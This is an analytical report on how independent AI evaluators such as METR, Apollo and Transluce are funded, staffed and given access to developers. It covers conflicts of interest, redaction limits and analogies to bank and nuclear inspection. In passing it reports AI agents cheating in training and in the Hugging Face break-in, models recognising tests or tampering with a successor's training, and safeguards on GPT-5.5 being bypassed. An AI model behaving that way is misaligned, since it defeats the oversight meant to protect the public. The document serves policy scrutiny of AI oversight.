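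Developers give METR free tokens, the units they use to measure and charge for use of their models. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said several developers gave it free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them. The standard disclosure form for medical journals covers free equipment, drugs and other materials as well as cash, and METR's disclosure would meet that standard. But METR's funding statement does not give the tokens' value, so readers cannot tell whether buying them would take 1% of its budget or 30%.

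METR has tightened its rules on donations. At the time of that appeal, it was willing to accept gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company.

Other evaluators have commercial interests. Apollo Research advertises its product, Watcher, on the site that hosts its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A group that sells products for overseeing AI may gain from reports that make people worry about AI.

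Developers and evaluators also disagree about how much business an evaluator can do with a developer it evaluates. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further and says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with developers. In December 2025, Anthropic and one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it can meet Anthropic's standard, but it appears to fail the Forum's.

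Some AI developers have invested in evaluators. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, four months after Scale announced an agreement to test models for the US government's AI safety institute. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire has an investor that would benefit from a report that made OpenAI look bad.

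Evaluators' donors can also have financial stakes in AI companies. METR has received money through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its very difficult problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was paying for the work.

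Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake in not disclosing its partnership with OpenAI sooner. He said that its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised verbally not to train models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

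The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the public model was a different version, OpenAI may have given the earlier one more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The secrecy still harmed mathematicians who might have refused to help a developer test its own models, because they lost the chance to decide. Disclosure in the final report would have come too late for them, so a disclosure rule should also require evaluators to inform potential contributors before they agree to help.

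### Moves between developers, non-profits and governments

People have moved between developers and evaluators in both directions. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left for METR in September 2026. Guidelight, like METR, is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Its chief executive was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which now funds METR.

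Government institutes recruit from the same companies. At the UK's AISI, the chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Some evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire. If METR, Transluce, Apollo and Goodfire all approved of the same safeguard, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the approval of four groups without such ties.

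### What AEF-1 and METR's policy require

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly and includes a checklist of specific kinds. The evaluator must disclose any shares that the developer's competitors own in it, and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

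The Forum's open letter adds that developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. It also says evaluators should have full editorial control and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.

METR uses its own, broader test. For each risk assessment, it records the full details of any potential conflict of interest among its staff and how those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading this record.

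This test can cover a friendship or a job offer that no checklist mentions. But METR applies it to itself, and people who all have friends at developers may underestimate how such friendships look to outsiders. Some forensic experts made a similar mistake when they thought that other kinds of expert were at risk of bias but they were not.

The public record may also be incomplete. METR sorts information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of secrecy, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

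### A published disclosure: METR at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

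METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also disclosed that it took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

Bak-Coleman also points to the report's disclosure that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. That was correct, because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic, but the question is too narrow to cover job talks. Readers know about them only because METR disclosed more than the question required.

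Other professions would have required more than disclosure. US federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. American accountants who discuss a job with a company they are auditing must leave the audit team. Recusal would have been hard for METR, because losing one full-time evaluator would have removed 40% of the team's effort. METR could have kept more of that effort by letting the evaluator collect data but not help write the conclusions.

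The team had room for judgement. Its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

But it is unclear which figure someone hoping for a job at Anthropic would prefer. Rapid progress could impress investors before the company sold shares to the public, or lead to demands for stricter safeguards. METR published the alternatives so that readers who distrust the team could see how much its choices affected the result.

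### How the criticisms compare with medical rules

Bak-Coleman argues that rules in medicine and other sciences long ago closed many of the loopholes that AEF-1 leaves open. He cites the journal *PNAS* and the procedures of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. Research institutions such as the Mayo Clinic and Sanford Burnham Prebys (*Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, 2024) also have their own rules on family finances. The table compares these and other medical rules with AEF-1.

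| Tie | AEF-1 | Rules in medicine and science |
|---|---|---|
| Past job or consulting | Asks only about simultaneous work | *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Job talks | No specific question | Nature journals ask about anticipated employment |
| Competitor owns part of the evaluator | Evaluator must disclose it | Heart guideline writers with ties to a competitor may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |
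| Relative owns shares in the developer | No specific question about, for example, a sibling | Mayo Clinic and Sanford Burnham Prebys cover partners or spouses and dependent children |
| Donor owns shares in the developer | Disclosure not required | Journals ask who funded a study, but not usually what the funder owns |

Bak-Coleman's objection about past work is convincing. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR by September 2025 worked on METR's May 2026 report on risks at several developers, including OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits the earlier job. Another researcher advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce study that tested the same model. Neither hid the earlier work, which Bak-Coleman found on their personal websites, but readers should not have to search for it. Adding questions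 to the checklist about work in the previous few years and talks about future jobs would take evaluators almost no effort.

He is partly right about competitors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still has in it, but it prohibits control only by the developer under test. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that rule. The announcements about Goodfire do not say whether Anthropic has any control over it.

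His objections about relatives and donors imply stricter rules than medicine usually has. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister before testing its models. The two medical institutions' rules would not cover this either, because they leave out siblings. AEF-1 is therefore not unusually lax on this point, though a wider rule could be reasonable in AI, where so many people know one another. Asking about donors' shares could also be reasonable, because a few donors support many of the evaluators.

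Bak-Coleman also complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and that about a third are to its writers' own work. Demortain's research on food and drug standards suggests an innocent explanation, that experts write rules from what their own field knows. But a rule that ignores past jobs also suits people who used to work for developers. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which explanation is right. The innocent one will be harder to believe if the Forum's members know about the omission and don't fix it in the next version.

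### Friends, shared offices and too few staff

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. As evidence of the closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

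Evaluators can fairly be compared with accountants. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that its auditors had become too close to executives at two clients. One case involved a romantic relationship. The commission did not have to show that any accounts were wrong, because auditors must appear independent as well as be independent.

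METR's statement about social ties is frank but too general to be very useful. METR does not disclose whether the people with close friends at Anthropic also evaluate Anthropic. METR could say how many members of each team have a close tie to the developer, and whether any of them drafted the conclusions, without naming anyone's friends or relatives.

A tie can also arise after the work ends. Curi reports that a close relative of a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation ended. A form completed during the investigation could not have recorded an appointment that nobody expected, but evaluators could add a note to a published report when they learn of a new tie.

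The critic who wants above all to prevent human extinction argues more broadly that evaluators need a different culture, friends and career prospects from developers. Otherwise, he says, they will look for the same dangers as developers do and will want their judgements to seem reasonable to friends who work for developers. This resembles Kwak's account of cultural capture and is just as hard to test. Some readers of the essay replied that financial regulators also hire from industry because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of inferring harm from personal ties.

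### The evaluators' defence

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing models. The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk has suggested that developers review one another's models, but every reviewer would then be a competitor. Large contractors such as Booz Allen have fewer personal ties to AI companies, but they sell evaluations to clients.

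METR also has to pay enough to attract people who could work for a developer. Its careers page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". High pay should make a future job at a developer less tempting, which gives staff less reason to slant a report in a developer's favor. But it also means METR needs more money from donors, and many people who have recently become rich enough to donate made their money from AI.

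Evaluators can also point to how much they disclose. Even Gyges praises METR's candour, and critics took much of their evidence from evaluators' own pages. A group that reveals its ties should not come off worse than one that keeps quiet about them. Still, the experiments on disclosure give little reason to think readers will discount a report by the right amount.

Evaluators' best defence is that they have published findings that embarrassed developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the company's report did not "adequately support" its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question framing, and said the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from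 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These reviews make it hard to argue that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. They do not rule out milder influence, because an evaluator could criticise a developer's reasoning but hesitate to call a model too dangerous to release. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in the November review, but it may have done so because the conclusion was correct.

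### The charge of a shared ideology

Some critics object mainly to what evaluators believe. Bass (2026), in a social media post calling for a congressional investigation, describes Anthropic, METR and their donors as an "ideological monoculture" that profits from fear of AI. He says a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and funds many of the groups that warn about AI. On this theory, harming Anthropic would leave METR's donors with less to give, so METR cannot risk it.

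The post's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll goes well beyond its evidence and contradicts METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. METR's list of supporters does not name the foundation, but the list is incomplete, and some of the pooled funds on it could pass on money from the same donors. Even if they do, a donor's fortune gives METR's staff a much weaker reason to favour Anthropic than a fee or a job offer would.

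The charge that evaluators think alike has more support. Bak-Coleman traces much of the Forum's membership to effective altruism money, and METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI. Critics disagree about the effect. Bass thinks evaluators exaggerate the danger, while the critic worried about extinction complains that they hardly mention it. He searched AISI's website for the word "extinction" and got no results.

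METR's supporters also include large foundations with no special connection to effective altruism. More than 100 people with varied views on AI signed the Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, including Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased algorithms, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who has warned of an AI takeover. But signing a letter is easier than getting access to a developer's systems, so the range of signatories does not mean that the teams inside developers are diverse.

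A shared outlook is most likely to affect which risks evaluators study. Evaluators who fear loss of control will naturally test for that, and may do so honestly and well while nobody examines how the same model affects lonely teenagers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. The Center is a member of the Forum, whose letter proposes embedding several organisations with different viewpoints and letting them say publicly where they disagree. That would do more about a shared outlook than recusal, which deals with one person's conflict at a time.

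### What a map of ties can show

Bak-Coleman has published an interactive map of connections between AI companies, billionaires, charities and evaluators. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes. He argues that we would not trust a safety group if oil companies' investors paid for it through a charity, and that evaluators need to be independent and also look independent.

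A map like this can show that evaluators are exposed to influence. It can help a developer or regulator decide who should stand aside, and reveal that two supposedly separate evaluators depend on the same donor. It is also good evidence about legitimacy, because people may reasonably refuse to trust a body with so many ties to the industry. The Health Effects Institute gets half of its core funding from vehicle and engine makers, and its history suggests that people might still accept such a body's findings if other people chose the researchers and checked the work.

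The map cannot show that any finding was biased. In a small field, ties will be common even if everyone is honest. If a quarter of qualified evaluators have worked for a developer, about 76% of randomly chosen teams of five would include at least one former employee (1 − 0.75⁵). The map would then link most teams to the industry, whether or not their work was good.

A public record also cannot show whether a tie biases an evaluator for or against a developer. A former employee may still admire the developer or may have left in anger. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire could make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, while the hope of more work from OpenAI could make it more lenient.

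Evaluators could collect better evidence themselves. Before a team discusses its results, each member could write down their own estimate of the risk and then declare any ties to the developer. A single team would be too small to reveal much, but after several years, researchers could check whether people with job offers, past employment or close friends at a developer consistently gave lower estimates than colleagues who had seen the same evidence.

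## Access agreements and the right to publish

Some of the evaluators with the closest ties to developers now want to work inside those companies, because they think outsiders cannot find certain risks. But a developer that lets evaluators in can limit what they see and publish, and can stop inviting them.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the developer is using the model, for example if the model tampers with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

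Apollo says tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. After that incident, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But according to MINT, the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's report, published the same day, said that cheating had increased during a training run and that training had then reinforced it, but readers had no independent account of this.

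An evaluator with access can also compare a developer's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two but it called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

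Even government testers can lack access when they need it. In April 2026, AISI found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly check the final version.

### How access can influence a report

A developer that controls access can influence the next report, even if it never makes a threat. In the earlier invented example, shading a report would lose an AI evaluator $160,000 on average, and its relationship with the developer was worth $2 million. Shading would therefore pay if an honest, unfavourable report lowered the chance of further work by more than 8 percentage points.

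Short agreements make it easier for a developer to put pressure on an evaluator, because the developer can decline to offer another. Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI and hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. The two organisations have not settled the details of that assessment, so Transluce will write its first report while the next job is still uncertain.

A developer may also have power over the current report. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account before publication. METR (2026) said the review had not changed its conclusions and that, by informal understanding, OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal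 oversight.

Confidentiality can also affect what evaluators say elsewhere. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on developers. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer is close to a particular capability. Developers would probably not share secrets with METR without some rule like this. However, an employee who knows that a common belief about a developer is wrong may be unable to correct it.

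### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced four agreements in November.

| Agreement | Subject | Employee-like access? | Limits on publication | Length |
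|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models | Yes | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | Continuing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people) | Whether models secretly work against their developer | No | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays, and must confirm findings that rest only on talks with staff | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | First phase covers one training run |
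| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the model's inner workings | No | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | Continuing |

Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) writes that the team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

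Anthropic had no veto over METR's November report on it, but it redacted most of the key evidence, so the report was not easy to check. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where redactions mattered, but found some hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR had tried a partial remedy in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). Readers learn more from this than from the redacted report alone, but they have to trust METR about the redactions as well as the risk.

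OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain limits on what it can publish, and treats this right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

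Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team but is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

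The restriction on internal-only models is the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of embedding evaluators inside a developer. Apollo's main argument for embedding was that severe risks may arise before a model's release. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing about the results.

Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. The committee can therefore act on a finding that the public never sees. Its independence is harder to judge. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by another group of critics, only two of the foundation's 11 directors, including Kolter, are not also directors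 of the company.

Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

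### The Forum's letter, OpenAI's pledge and the White House accord

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators six days after Altman's pledge. The forum asks developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. It also wants evaluators to be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Developers could redact only as much as necessary to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

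METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest on access. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does well on openness about its terms and on contact with the board, but falls short on access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

A report could satisfy the Forum's rule on redactions with most of its evidence missing. The rule allows a developer to protect intellectual property, and Anthropic could plausibly say that its redactions did this. The letter limits how long the redaction process can take but does not say when developers should release what they removed. An expiry date for each redaction would help, because a detail that could benefit a competitor this year may be of little use in two years. Once a redaction expired, other researchers could check the original conclusion, though too late to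 affect the model's release.

Access agreements also need to limit how long developers can delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors on 22 September give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a model is too risky to release, because the delay could last until after the developer has decided whether to release it.

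Anthropic says that companies signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But a pledge to partner with evaluators is much weaker than Altman's, because a six-week pilot would satisfy it just as permanent access to the whole company would.

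### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

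Two of the three fired OpenAI safety team members, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

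OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct by the three safety researchers it fired, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 9 October statement, which alleged a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a joint letter, they denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

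Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. A company can legitimately dismiss people who break reasonable rules on secrets, and contact with an evaluator does not excuse every disclosure. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the first fear has not come true. The limits on access in November are consistent with the second fear, but OpenAI might have imposed them even without this case.

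Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A Californian law passed in 2025 protects some AI developers' employees when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but not when they report them to private evaluators such as METR. An access agreement could fill part of this gap by stating which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and by requiring someone outside their management to review any discipline that follows.

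### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But real resident inspectors have legal powers, which supports Gyges's objection that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States. By law, its examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

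The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require plants to give inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, so the rules are a close precedent for "employee-like access". Plant staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming, and inspectors can speak to workers in private. Federal law forbids employers to punish workers who report safety violations to the commission. The commission can order an unsafe plant to shut down.

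An embedded AI evaluator has none of these powers. Anthropic gives METR access similar to a resident inspector's, but does so voluntarily. OpenAI approves Transluce's team and controls which employees Apollo can talk to freely.

Banking also differs from AI evaluation in how much becomes public. Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not normally publish even its own rating. The system can still work because the regulator can act on what its examiners find. METR and Apollo can only persuade others to act, so redacting their reports weakens them far more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

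Legal powers do not prevent inspectors from growing too close to the companies they oversee. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. His report, based largely on interviews with the bank's staff, described excessive deference to the banks it supervised and a reluctance to challenge superiors. One employee told him that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job. The interviews are good evidence of how working there felt to some staff, but they cannot show how many decisions would have been different without capture.

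A dispute at the New York Fed resembles the one at OpenAI. The Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after about seven months. She said she had refused to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed rejected her account and said it based personnel decisions on performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

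Regulators rotate staff to try to keep them from growing too close to the companies they inspect. The Comptroller's office has usually replaced the lead examiner at a large bank after five years, and the nuclear commission has generally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Congress made that rule in 2004, after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank went to work there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. A new inspector has to learn how the place works, however, and this drawback of rotation would be serious in AI, where few people could take over.

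*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, provides stronger evidence on changing examiners. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which let the researchers compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no sign that the prospect of industry jobs explained the state examiners' leniency, which was related partly to greater concern for the local economy. A similar comparison would be possible if METR and Apollo took turns assessing the same developer on a schedule that neither side could change, though it would need many more reports than exist today.

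Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The resident inspectors had not found the damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a safety shutdown largely to spare its owner the expense. The commission's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right about the motive, the failure lay partly with officials far from the plant, and rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

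### The double-blind audit of Gemini

Some tests do not require an evaluator to move in. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a problem with secrets on both sides. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to hide and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the equivalents for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both sets overlap:

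P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may want to run a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The developer may want to see the test questions, which the evaluator needs to hide so that nobody can train the model on them. In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's computers in readable form and has to trust the developer not to keep them.

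In August 2026, AVERI and Google reported a test designed to keep both sets of secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and the questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MINT describes how it worked:

1. Google and AVERI each prepared code, for running the model and handling the questions. They could hide trade secrets in it, but the hidden parts were supposed to use only approved operations that could not send data out.
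2. Both sides approved the code before it ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware produced a signed record of which code was running.
3. The encrypted questions and the encrypted weights entered the enclave, where the model answered the questions.
4. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and sent Google a confidential report.

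AVERI still had to trust Google in several places. Some of Google's code was too hard to adapt, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved operations. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the record of what was running. Even a perfect record of the code would not prove that the weights inside were the ones customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could swap in a different version of a model between the test and the release.

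The project cites an estimate that the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The test ran on a single graphics processor, and the team next aims to run tests on clusters of processors, which the largest models need.

The public learned how the method worked but not how Gemini performed, because AVERI and Google published no safety score and AVERI's report to Google remains confidential. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test using its own private questions about content harmful in Singapore. AVERI took no payment for its work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

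A method like this would suit back-checks on benchmark scores, because a second evaluator could test the same model without revealing its questions. Both sides could agree before the test that the evaluator will publish the score, to prevent the developer from suppressing a bad result. The method would not help an evaluator interview staff or find out why a model began to cheat during training, so it could replace only part of what embedded evaluators do.

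## Disputed AI tests and who decides what counts as valid

An evaluator with full access to a developer and no conflicts of interest can still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Good Laboratory Practice did not prevent this problem in chemical testing either. Whether a test is valid depends partly on the claim it is used to support. A biology quiz may accurately measure what a model knows about viruses but still be poor evidence of whether the model could help someone make one.

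AI researchers have been slow to check their tests in this way. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. Several of these researchers work for AI developers, so the complaint does not come only from the industry's critics.

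### From a timed task to a policy claim

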